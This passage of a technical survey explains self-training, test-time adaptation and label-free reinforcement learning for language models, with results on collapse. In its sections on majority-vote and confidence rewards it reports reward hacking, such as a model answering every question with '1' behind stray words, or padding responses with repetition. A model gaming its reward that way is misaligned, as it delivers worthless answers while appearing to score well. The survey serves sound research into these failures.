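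Even the plain method included a penalty for assigning all images to one class and a term that lowers entropy. When Arazo and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight from 0.8 to 0.1 and raised the entropy term's weight from 0.4 to 2, the error on CIFAR-10 with both remedies and 500 labels rose from 13.7% to 84.0%. Random guessing among the dataset's ten classes gives 90% error.

### When self-training corrects errors

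A classifier can still become more accurate than the pseudo-labels it learns from. Wei and colleagues prove this under two assumptions, for data in which small changes, such as a slight crop or shift in colour, do not change the true class. They call two examples neighbours if making such changes to both can produce the same result.

Expansion means that every small set of examples from a class has a neighbourhood several times its own size. If $P_i$ measures shares of class $i$ and $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is the set $V$ together with its neighbours, then

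$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

for every $V$ no larger than $\bar a$, the largest share of any class that the pseudo-labels get wrong. The theorem requires $\bar a$ to be below 1/3 and the growth factor $c$, which it caps at $1/\bar a$, to be above 3.

Separation means that permitted changes can move only a small share $\mu$ of examples across the true boundary between classes.

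The new classifier minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency under the permitted changes. If $e$ is the error rate of the pseudo-labels, the error of the best such classifier is at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,e + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

The argument is easiest to follow when $\mu = 0$ and the classifier always gives neighbours the same label.

1. Let $V$ be the examples that both the pseudo-labels and the new classifier get wrong, and suppose that $V$ is larger than $e/(c-1)$.
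2. By expansion, $V$ and its neighbours in the same class cover at least $c$ times the size of $V$. All the wrong pseudo-labels together cover less than $c-1$ times the size of $V$. So the neighbours with correct pseudo-labels outnumber $V$.
3. The classifier gives these neighbours the same wrong labels as $V$, so it disagrees with their correct pseudo-labels.
4. By copying the mistakes in $V$, the classifier avoids one disagreement for each example in $V$, but it incurs more than that among the neighbours. The true labelling would score better, so the best classifier can't have such a large $V$.

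By the same counting argument, the classifier's errors on correctly pseudo-labelled examples are at most $e/(c-1)$, which gives the factor of 2. With $c = 6$, if 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the classifier is wrong on at most 4% of examples. With $c = 3$, the bound is 10%, which is no improvement.

Now suppose that a fifth of all cow photographs show cows on beaches, and that all of these have the pseudo-label "camel". No crop or colour change turns a beach into a meadow, so the beach cows have no neighbours outside their own group, and $c = 1$. A classifier can label them all camels, agree with every pseudo-label and be perfectly consistent. The starting error is below one third, but nothing corrects it, because no mislabelled photograph has a correctly labelled neighbour.

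Checking the expansion assumption requires the entire distribution of possible images, which nobody has for real photographs. Wei and colleagues therefore examined images from a generative model, where neighbours are easy to produce. The theorem also assumes the pseudo-labels are fixed, so it doesn't cover a model that keeps relabelling the data as it learns. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes comparable guarantees for linear classifiers, and one of these guarantees also depends on assumptions about the starting point.

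### Adapting to unlabelled test images

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model without gold labels. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs may later have to classify images with fog or sensor noise, when the original data are no longer available. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) lowered the entropy of the predictions on each batch of test images. It changed less than 1% of the parameters, the scales and shifts in the layers that normalise the network's internal features. It also used the test images to recompute the averages those layers rely on. The table shows error rates on images with artificial corruptions (the names ending in "-C") and on digits from a different source than the training digits.

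| Test data | No adaptation | New averages only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| ImageNet-C | – | 49.9% | 44.0% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 71.3% | – | 79.8% |

On the first two datasets, most of the improvement came from the new averages, and lowering the entropy added three to five points. In the last row, the classifier was already wrong on most images, and Tent made it worse.

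Learning from correct predictions can't explain most of Tent's accuracy gain on a noisy version of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are more often right, which suggests that the images with correct, confident predictions teach the classifier about the others. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *The Entropy Enigma*. They ran Tent on one part of the dataset and measured accuracy on another. Accuracy rose by 12.4 points with all images, and by 10.5 points without the 45% that the classifier had initially labelled correctly. It still rose by 7.9 points when they removed every image whose correct label was among the classifier's top ten guesses.

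They explain this by changes in the embeddings from which the network picks a label. At first, the embeddings of the test images form tighter clusters that stay close to those of the original training images, so the classifier labels more of them correctly. After many steps, the clusters keep tightening but drift away from the positions that the classifier learned to recognise, and accuracy falls.

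To check this, they ran Tent for 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted images. The clusters tightened in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy rose and while it fell. Tighter clusters went with larger gains during the rise (correlation 0.70), and drift from the training images went with larger losses during the fall (correlation −0.79). These correlations fit the account well but don't prove that drift causes the losses. There is no fixed stopping point, because the number of steps before accuracy peaks varies with the data. Measuring the drift also requires the training images.

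The same experiments produced a new way to estimate accuracy. Press and colleagues counted how many predictions changed during adaptation, giving more weight to those that had been confident. A classifier whose predictions change often was probably inaccurate at the start. Over 23 datasets, their estimate of the original classifier's accuracy was off by 5.75 points on average, about 30% less than the best earlier method's. They needed gold labels from other corrupted images to convert the count into an accuracy.

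### Long and mixed streams

Early tests of these methods were short. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced CCC, a benchmark in which one kind of image corruption gradually turns into another. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the standard sequence. Three of the methods below use the same filtered entropy, which leaves out uncertain predictions and predictions that resemble earlier ones. The figures are accuracies.

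| Method | Standard sequence | CCC, easy | CCC, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% |
| New averages only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Filtered entropy | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% |
| Filtered entropy, penalty for parameter drift | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% |
| Filtered entropy, reset every 1,000 steps | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% |

Without the drift penalty, filtered entropy did better on the standard sequence than with it, but on the medium version of CCC its accuracy ended far below the unadapted classifier's. Resetting all parameters to their original values every 1,000 steps prevented this. The drift penalty was less dependable. With a vision transformer, another type of network, accuracy was 38.5% with the penalty, 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% with resetting.

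Mixed streams can cause failures sooner. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that Tent could fail when a stream mixed several corruptions, came in very small batches or had an uneven mix of classes. All three distort the averages in batch-normalisation layers. Networks whose normalisation doesn't depend on the batch were more stable, but under severe noise they could still collapse. Collapse is the late stage in which confidence nears its maximum while accuracy falls sharply. Here, the collapsed networks gave every image the same label. One of the paper's remedies treats very low average entropy as a warning sign and resets the parameters, even though low entropy is the stated aim of the training.

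Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace collapse to errors that exist before adaptation begins. Only 0.2% of ImageNet-C images with heavy fog show geysers, but the classifier labelled 25.5% of them as geysers before adaptation and 99.3% after entropy minimisation. They found the same pattern in tissue images from different hospitals, where about half the images show tumours. At one hospital, adaptation raised the share labelled as tumours from 37.2% to 47.6%, closer to the true share. At another, the share fell from 15.0% to zero. The classifier must have mislabelled at least 70% of the tumours at that hospital before adaptation, well above the one-third limit in Wei and colleagues' theorem.

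The last stage of this process has a short proof in *CAMA* (2026). If all images in a batch have the same most likely class, that class's average probability $\bar p$ satisfies

$$\bar p \ge e^{-L}$$

where $L$ is the average entropy. At an entropy of 0.1, the class already has at least 90% of the probability, and further training can only bring it closer to 100%. The fog example started far from that condition, so the proof explains how a collapse finishes and not how it begins. To stop it earlier, Nielen and colleagues give less weight to images in classes that the classifier predicts often, and they report that this prevented collapse.

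Even when a model doesn't collapse, its final entropy can be a poor indicator of its accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) ran one entropy-based method on blurred images with different random seeds. Two runs ended with nearly equal entropies, 0.247 and 0.241, but their accuracies were 45.1% and 34.6%.

### Labels from an older copy of the model

In speech recognition, researchers often train a model on labelled recordings and on pseudo-labels that the model keeps producing as it learns. *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start* (2022) warns that, without constraints, these pseudo-labels can quickly reinforce themselves until they are trivial. *SlimIPL* (2020) describes runs in which the transcriptions became empty. It addresses this by caching some pseudo-labels from earlier versions of the model, so the newest version doesn't supply all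 the labels. With at least ten entries in the cache, training never diverged. Runs that converged without a cache did about as well, so the cache improved stability but not accuracy.

The type of pseudo-label matters too. Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues, in *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR*, compared hard labels, which give one transcription, with soft labels, which give the model's probabilities for each short stretch of sound. With 100 hours of labelled speech, hard labels reduced the word error rate on a difficult test set from 18.1% to 8.2%. With soft labels and the same settings, training diverged, and the model increasingly predicted "blank", the symbol for no letter, at every moment. Making the cache ten times larger stabilised training and gave an error rate of 9.5%, which fell to 8.7% when hard labels were added. With only ten hours of labelled speech, soft labels alone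 didn't work at any cache size they tried. The researchers suspect that hard labels help because they require a coherent sequence, whereas a model trained on soft labels can match its own predictions perfectly by always predicting blank. The labelled recordings didn't prevent the collapse, because the model memorised them while its pseudo-labels for everything else became blank.

Another common remedy is to train the model, the "student", on labels from a "teacher" whose parameters are a moving average of the student's. At each step the teacher keeps a share $\beta$ (usually 0.999) of its old parameters and takes the rest from the student. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that the original model's weight in the teacher after $n$ steps is $\beta^n$. With $\beta = 0.999$, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and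 less than 0.01% after 10,000, by which time the teacher has absorbed the student's errors.

After one pass through ImageNet-C, a student trained to match its teacher's predictions was 27.3% accurate when the teacher kept changing during adaptation and 28.8% accurate when the teacher was frozen. After twenty repetitions of the sequence, accuracy was 7.9% with the changing teacher and 31.3% with the frozen one, compared with 18.0% for a model that wasn't adapted. Across four published methods, five long streams and two batch sizes, the original version of the method ended at least a point below the unadapted model in 21 of the 40 combinations. With a frozen teacher, that happened in three. The student can outperform its frozen teacher because the two receive differently altered versions of each image, so the student has to learn more than the teacher's answers.

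Freezing the teacher also limits how much the student can improve. One of the four methods, CoTTA, reached 52.8% accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C sequence with its moving teacher and only 35.4% with a frozen one. But with the moving teacher, CoTTA misclassified a growing number of images that the original model had classified correctly, while that number stayed level with the frozen one. A slower-moving teacher, with $\beta = 0.9999$, also beat the frozen one over twenty repetitions but fell far below it over a hundred. A user would need gold labels or knowledge of how long the stream will last to choose the better teacher in advance.

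## What happens when a language model is rewarded for confidence or agreement?

Results for language models have been much the same as for classifiers. In 2025, several groups reported that models trained on their own votes or confidence became far better at mathematics. When researchers trained longer, the gains often disappeared, and one model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

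### Gains from majority voting

In their majority-vote experiments on unlabelled test questions, Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question for the vote and trained the model on 32 of them. The benchmarks were AIME 2024 and AMC (two American mathematics competitions), MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The table shows the mean accuracy, in per cent, of sampled responses before and after training. In the model names, the number before "B" is the size in billions of parameters.

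| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
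| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

The gains in mathematics are large, especially for the Qwen models, but accuracy on the science questions hardly moved. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the 27-point gain of Qwen2.5-Math-7B amounts to about eight questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained this model on MATH-500 with the gold labels instead, accuracy rose along nearly the same curve.

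A model that only learned to copy its own majority vote would end up about as accurate as that vote. Zuo and colleagues report that, after training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's mean accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points above the starting model's majority vote. They attribute this to repeating the vote during training, since a better model produces better labels. But when Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on test questions, its majority vote improved only modestly, so a user could have had much of the benefit by taking a majority vote over 32 samples from the untrained model.

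Training worked on AIME 2024 even though most of the pseudo-labels were wrong. At the start, the majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers were scattered. Its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of all its answers, so most wrong responses did not match even a wrong label and correctly received a reward of zero.

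Reward accuracy makes the reward look more informative than it is. Suppose 17 of 100 responses give the same wrong answer and are rewarded, 3 give the right answer, and 80 give other wrong answers. The reward accuracy is 80% because those 80 responses correctly go unrewarded, yet all 17 rewarded responses are wrong and training penalises the 3 right ones. High reward accuracy can therefore mean only that the model is usually wrong in many different ways.

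### Gains from confidence

Other methods from 2025 reward confidence instead of agreement. Intuitor, by Zhao and colleagues, rewards self-certainty, and RENT, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, rewards negative token entropy. Agarwal and colleagues tried both token entropy and the average log-probability of a response.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compared these three rewards under the same conditions. They trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, which had learned to continue text but not been further trained to follow instructions. Training used 7,500 mathematics problems with eight responses per problem, and the tests were school problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. Accuracy rose for about 20 steps, at first matching or beating training with gold labels, then declined, eventually below where it had started. In some runs the updates became extremely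 large and the responses suddenly became shorter.

Each step used 128 problems, so the peak came after roughly 2,600 problems, about a third of the training set. The decline therefore began before the model had seen any problem twice.

Zhang and colleagues also counted words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a turn or a further step in the reasoning. Models tend to be uncertain at these points because the text could continue in several ways. A reward for low entropy therefore discourages these words, and they became less frequent during training. The researchers suggest that this decline is why accuracy first rises and then falls. A model that digresses too much benefits from using fewer of these words, but it can't correct a mistake if it never reconsiders its reasoning.

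### From near parity to a single answer

Shafayat and colleagues ran the clearest test of what happens when voting continues over a large set of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 questions per step and 32 responses per question, using a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO. Separate runs used questions from MATH (12,000 problems), older AIME competitions (919) and DAPO (17,398 problems, mostly from a competition training site). They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, which they did not use for training.

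With MATH and the older AIME questions, training on the majority vote reached about the same peak accuracy as training on gold labels. On all three training sets, the peak was around double the starting accuracy. With DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with gold labels but peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the gold-label run's final accuracy. It then collapsed while the gold-label run kept improving. With MATH, accuracy also collapsed when training continued beyond two passes through the data.

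By step 1,200 of the DAPO run, the model answered every question with 1. One question asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, and the correct answer is 8. Before training, the model had begun to work through it, noting that the square root of 2023 is about 44.98. After training, it wrote the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. Other responses had different stray words or symbols before the answer.

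To see why this earns the maximum reward, let $p_\theta(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the model's final answer to question $x$ is $a$. With many samples, the majority vote picks the most probable answer, so the average reward is close to

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_a p_\theta(a \mid x)\Big]$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same answer to the same question. A model that solves every problem gets 1, and so does a model that repeats one wrong answer for each problem. The formula doesn't compare answers to different questions, so a model that answers "1" to everything also gets the maximum.

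Shafayat and colleagues argue that training is most likely to end with the model giving the same answer to every question when that is easier to learn than solving the problems. A constant answer requires no understanding of the question. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, training it to answer 1 where 1 wins the vote also makes 1 more likely on other questions, where it may then win more votes. Once all responses agree, their advantages are zero, so the reward does not move the model away from that answer.

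The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. Suppose the model learns to write, with certainty, ten tokens that each had a probability of 1 in 20,000 before training. The divergence is then $10 \ln 20{,}000 \approx 99$, so with the coefficient of 0.001 the penalty is about 0.1, while raising agreement from 60% to 100% adds 0.4 to the reward.

The reward also depends only on the final answer, so the stray words don't lower it. Shafayat and colleagues found that these words were close to random, so the model's token entropy was high even though its final answers were unanimous. In this run, the reward and the divergence from the original model both jumped just as accuracy fell.

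### Shorter answers, repetition and slow decline

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could avoid the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on gold labels. Later, accuracy and reward accuracy both fell while the share of responses matching the vote kept rising, which is reward hacking.

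They varied the sampling temperature, the size of the batches, the KL penalty and the number of responses per question for five different rewards. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but nearly all runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The five rewards did not all fail in the same way:

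| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Sequence probability | Responses became too short |
| Token entropy | Responses filled up with repetition |
| Average log-probability | Responses filled up with repetition |

Sequence probability favours short responses because every additional token lowers the product. The two averaged rewards can instead be improved by adding predictable text. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. If the model adds 800 tokens of repeated text with an average entropy of 0.01, the average over the whole response falls to $(200 \times 0.5 + 800 \times 0.01)/1000 \approx 0.11$, so the reward improves although the solution is no better.

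He and colleagues suggest that performance declined more slowly with majority voting because that reward depends only on final answers, so the model can't gain by manipulating individual tokens. They consider self-certainty less aggressive than maximising probability directly. Training did not collapse with either reward within one pass through the data.

The same reward can fail in different ways, however. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* compared four confidence rewards on 6,753 programming problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length. The fourth reward was the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. By step 100, the average response had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 with all four rewards. When the reward came from test cases instead, responses still averaged about 5,300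 tokens.

In the same paper's tests of individual settings, the entropy reward instead pushed responses towards the 8,192-token limit when the model sampled 16 responses per problem. With 8 or 12, the responses became short. The reward formula was the same in each case, so the formula alone isn't enough to predict which shortcut a model will learn.

The run that used token entropy briefly had the best result on the programming test, with 16.6% accuracy at step 30, compared with 15.4% at step 100 for the run with test cases. But the entropy run then declined, and the self-certainty run had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Performance also fell on the mathematics test AIME 2024. In the run that rewarded the probability gap, pass@32 dropped from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105, so on some questions none of the model's 32 samples was right any more.

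The researchers then tried to repair the models with 40 steps of training on real test cases. Accuracy reached 15.1% when this training started from step 50 of the self-certainty run, almost the same as training with test cases from the beginning, but only 12.0% when it started from step 105. With token entropy, the later starting point still led to 14.8%. Longer training on confidence can therefore make a model harder to improve, though how much depends on the reward.

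Step counts in these papers aren't directly comparable because the number of questions per step differs. The last column below gives each step count as the number of questions processed, counting repeats.

| Experiment | Reward | Event | Steps | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Token entropy | Peak | 30 | 1,900 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three confidence rewards | Peak | 20 | 2,600 |
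| Programming problems | Average log-probability | Peak | 50 | 3,200 |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | Majority vote | Peak | 400–600 | 6,400–9,600 |
| He and colleagues, DAPO | Most stable settings | Collapse | 1,000 | about 70,000 |

The confidence rewards peaked sooner than majority voting, as the failures in He and colleagues' comparison suggest. But the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the reward, because the models, tasks and settings also differed, and a collapse comes later than a peak.

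### Different models and subjects

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems, such as finding the largest island in a grid. They trained each model on 1,024 questions that it had answered correctly in some but not all of 16 attempts.

Majority voting led to lasting improvement only for the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed to a single output after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

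These results seem to contradict those of Zuo and colleagues, who reported gains for Llama and Mistral models. Zuo and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions, while Rahman and colleagues used separate tests. Rahman and colleagues also removed the questions that a model always answered correctly, which are the ones where its vote is most dependable. Either difference could explain Rahman and colleagues' weaker results, and neither paper isolates their effects.

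Zhang and colleagues also report little improvement, and in some cases a decline, for instruct models, which have had further training to follow instructions. They attribute this to low initial entropy. An instruct model is already fairly confident, so a reward for confidence has less to add. To test the idea, they built intermediate models by averaging the parameters of a base model and its instruct version:

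$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then trained models with different values of $r$ on self-certainty and concluded that high initial entropy favours improvement and low initial entropy prevents it.

Rahman and colleagues found that variety alone doesn't make a model trainable. When both models were trained with gold labels on eight questions, Llama produced more varied responses than Qwen but improved less on new questions. Many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them, according to a language model grader. Rahman and colleagues grouped whole responses by meaning, whereas the other paper measured entropy, which concerns individual tokens. A model can be uncertain about its wording, or produce many kinds of bad argument, without having a better solution for training to reinforce.

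The difference between Qwen and Llama seems to come from their earlier training. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Base on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. Majority voting then improved its accuracy on separate mathematics tests. When the second stage used final solutions without the reasoning, voting didn't help, even though the model had seen the same mathematical text. The standard instruct version of Llama didn't improve either.

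He et al. likewise conclude that the timing of collapse depends more on what the model knows before training than on engineering choices. But there is still no formal account of when a model's pseudo-labels are reliable, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to designing methods that use them.

Using larger models hasn't solved the problem so far. Shafayat and colleagues repeated their experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base. It was stable on MATH, gave mixed results on the older AIME questions and collapsed on DAPO. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B deteriorated much like the 1.5B model, while Qwen3-4B kept longer responses under two of the four rewards.

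The largest model in these experiments is Qwen2.5-32B. Zuo and colleagues improved it by training it on its own votes, but they used only small benchmarks, where collapse is less common. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a 32B model would avoid collapse in a long run on thousands of different questions.

### Random rewards, answer format and contamination

Even a real rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the model learned anything about correctness from the label-free signal. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments by Shao and colleagues (2025) in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes matched the results of gold labels. They add that techniques which work on one model family often fail on another.

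A random reward contains no information about which responses are good. Every response has an expected advantage of zero, so without clipping, the training steps would cancel out on average. Any systematic improvement must come from another part of the procedure.

One possible source is the clipping rule in GRPO. With a common setting, the rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has risen by 20% in an update, and to lower it further once it has fallen by 20%. A token that already has a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so the rule can limit only its decreases. Over many random rewards, this could make likely tokens more likely. If a model's most common approaches are its best ones, its accuracy would improve, and training on a label-free reward could improve accuracy in the same way.

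A model can also keep much of its gain from training when many of the labels are wrong. Rahman and colleagues took 2,048 questions and replaced some of the gold labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama on mathematics and science, and Qwen on graph problems, did worse once half the labels were wrong. These rewards weren't random, since the remaining correct labels may have produced much of the improvement. But the result makes improvement in a Qwen model weak evidence that its pseudo-labels were mostly right.

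A model can also gain accuracy by learning to present answers in the expected format. Graders check for a final answer in a particular place and mark a response wrong if the answer isn't there or the response hits the length limit before reaching it. Zhang and colleagues separated formatting mistakes from wrong answers and found that most of the early improvement came from following instructions better. Reasoning improved only a little, then declined after step 20.

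The scores of Zuo and colleagues suggest something similar. They divided MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately:

| Difficulty | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 | 784 |
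| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 |

Before training, the model did worse on the easiest problems than on those of medium difficulty, and its responses to the easiest ones were the longest. It probably often kept writing after it had solved the problem, or failed to give its answer in the required form. A lack of mathematical ability can't explain the pattern. Responses averaged 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072, which suggests that many were cut off. With training, the model improved most on the easiest problems, and its responses to them shortened the most.

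Qwen2.5-32B also started with a lower MATH-500 score (55.8%) than Qwen2.5-7B (60.5%). A model more than four times the size is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, so the 32B model's starting score probably understates its ability.

Majority-vote training may nearly match gold-label training early on because both teach the model to give complete answers in the right format. On DAPO, the gold-label run kept improving after those easy gains, whereas the majority-vote run collapsed.

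Format can't easily explain all the gains. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B already had extensive training in reasoning and space for 32,768 tokens, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 51.7% to 69.2%. That is a gain of about five questions on a 30-question test, and the model trained on those same questions. On MATH-500, where it had less room to improve, it gained 1.3 points. The evidence therefore suggests that format accounts for a large share of the base models' gains, but it doesn't give a single percentage for all the reported gains.

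Contamination is another possible explanation. If a model has seen test questions and their solutions in its original training data, a reward for confidence may just bring out answers it has memorised. This is a particular concern for older public benchmarks such as MATH-500 and AIME 2024. AIME 2025 is a better test for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because the model came out in 2024. When Shafayat and colleagues trained it on MATH, majority voting raised its AIME 2025 score as much as gold labels did. Memorised solutions to that test can't explain the gain, although better formatting still could.

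## Why does rewarding agreement raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others?

Rewarding agreement makes a model give its most common answer to a question even more often, so accuracy rises on questions where that answer is right and falls on questions where it is wrong. A short calculation for a single question shows how fast accuracy changes and where it settles. Extending the calculation to a whole test predicts a maximum accuracy, which some trained models have exceeded.

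### One question on its own

Suppose a researcher trains a model on one question only, with the KL penalty described earlier. If the reward stays fixed, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

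The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

With the majority-vote reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every majority response by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone, and rescales. If $p$ is the share of responses that end in the majority answer, a full update changes its odds to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

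In this example, $\beta = 1$, so each update multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and the majority answer starts with a share of 0.40. In the last row of the table, the majority answer is wrong and the right answer starts at 0.35.

| | Start | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the majority answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy if the majority answer is right | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
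| Accuracy if the majority answer is wrong | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The majority answer's share grows identically in both cases, because the correct answer appears nowhere in the formula.

The table follows the derivation of He and colleagues, which resets the reference to the current model after every update. With a fixed reference and an unchanged vote, the best share would stay at 0.64 no matter how long training continued. The choice of reference makes little difference in practice, because $\beta$ is usually far below 1. At $\beta = 0.04$, a single full update multiplies the odds by about 72 billion.

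### Does the share reach 100%?

Real training takes small steps and never completes a full update. Theorem 1 of He and colleagues covers this case under the assumptions that the same answer wins every vote and that its share rises at every step. The share then converges to 1, and the remaining gap is multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each step.

Those two assumptions aren't enough. A share that goes from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on rises at every step but never passes 0.60. The proof in the appendix makes a stronger assumption, that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update. If step $k$ covers a fraction $\eta_k$, and $\alpha = e^{1/\beta}$, the gap $\epsilon_k = 1 - p_k$ follows

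$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k\left(1 - \eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}\right)$$

The proof also contains an inequality that points the wrong way. It assumes the factor in brackets is largest near $p = 1$, where it is smallest. With $\beta = 1$ and a full step from 0.40, the stated bound would put the new gap at no more than 0.22, but the gap in the table is 0.36. The share still converges to 1. Since $p_k$ only rises, the factor never exceeds its value at the starting share with the smallest permitted step, and that value is below 1. The rate $e^{-1/\beta}$ holds only for full steps as the share approaches 1. If each step covers a tenth of the distance, with $\beta = 1$, the gap eventually shrinks by 6% per step instead of 63%.

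Gradient training may not satisfy even the stronger assumption. In a model whose only adjustable score is the log-odds of the majority answer, the gradient of the expected reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that answer's share. A small step therefore raises $p$ by an amount proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. As $p$ nears 1, this increase becomes a vanishing fraction of the remaining gap, $1-p$. The share still approaches 1, but more and more slowly.

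He et al. trained a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 responses per vote. The majority answer's share rose from between 7% and 15% at the first step to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps, and on each problem that answer stayed the same throughout. Over the second half of training, the gap between its share and 100% shrank by roughly 6% to 12% per step.

Votes in ordinary training are much less steady, because the model might give only eight responses per question. In the example with shares of 0.40 and 0.35, the second answer would win outright in more than a third of eight-response votes, assuming the remaining responses are too scattered to win. With 1,024 responses, it would win about 3% of the time. On close questions, chance early in training can therefore decide which answer takes over, and the first assumption of Theorem 1 fails.

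### From one question to a whole test

If training on one question never affected another, and the model always settled on the answer it gave most often before training, final accuracy would equal the share of questions for which that answer is right. A majority vote over a very large number of samples from the untrained model would have the same accuracy.

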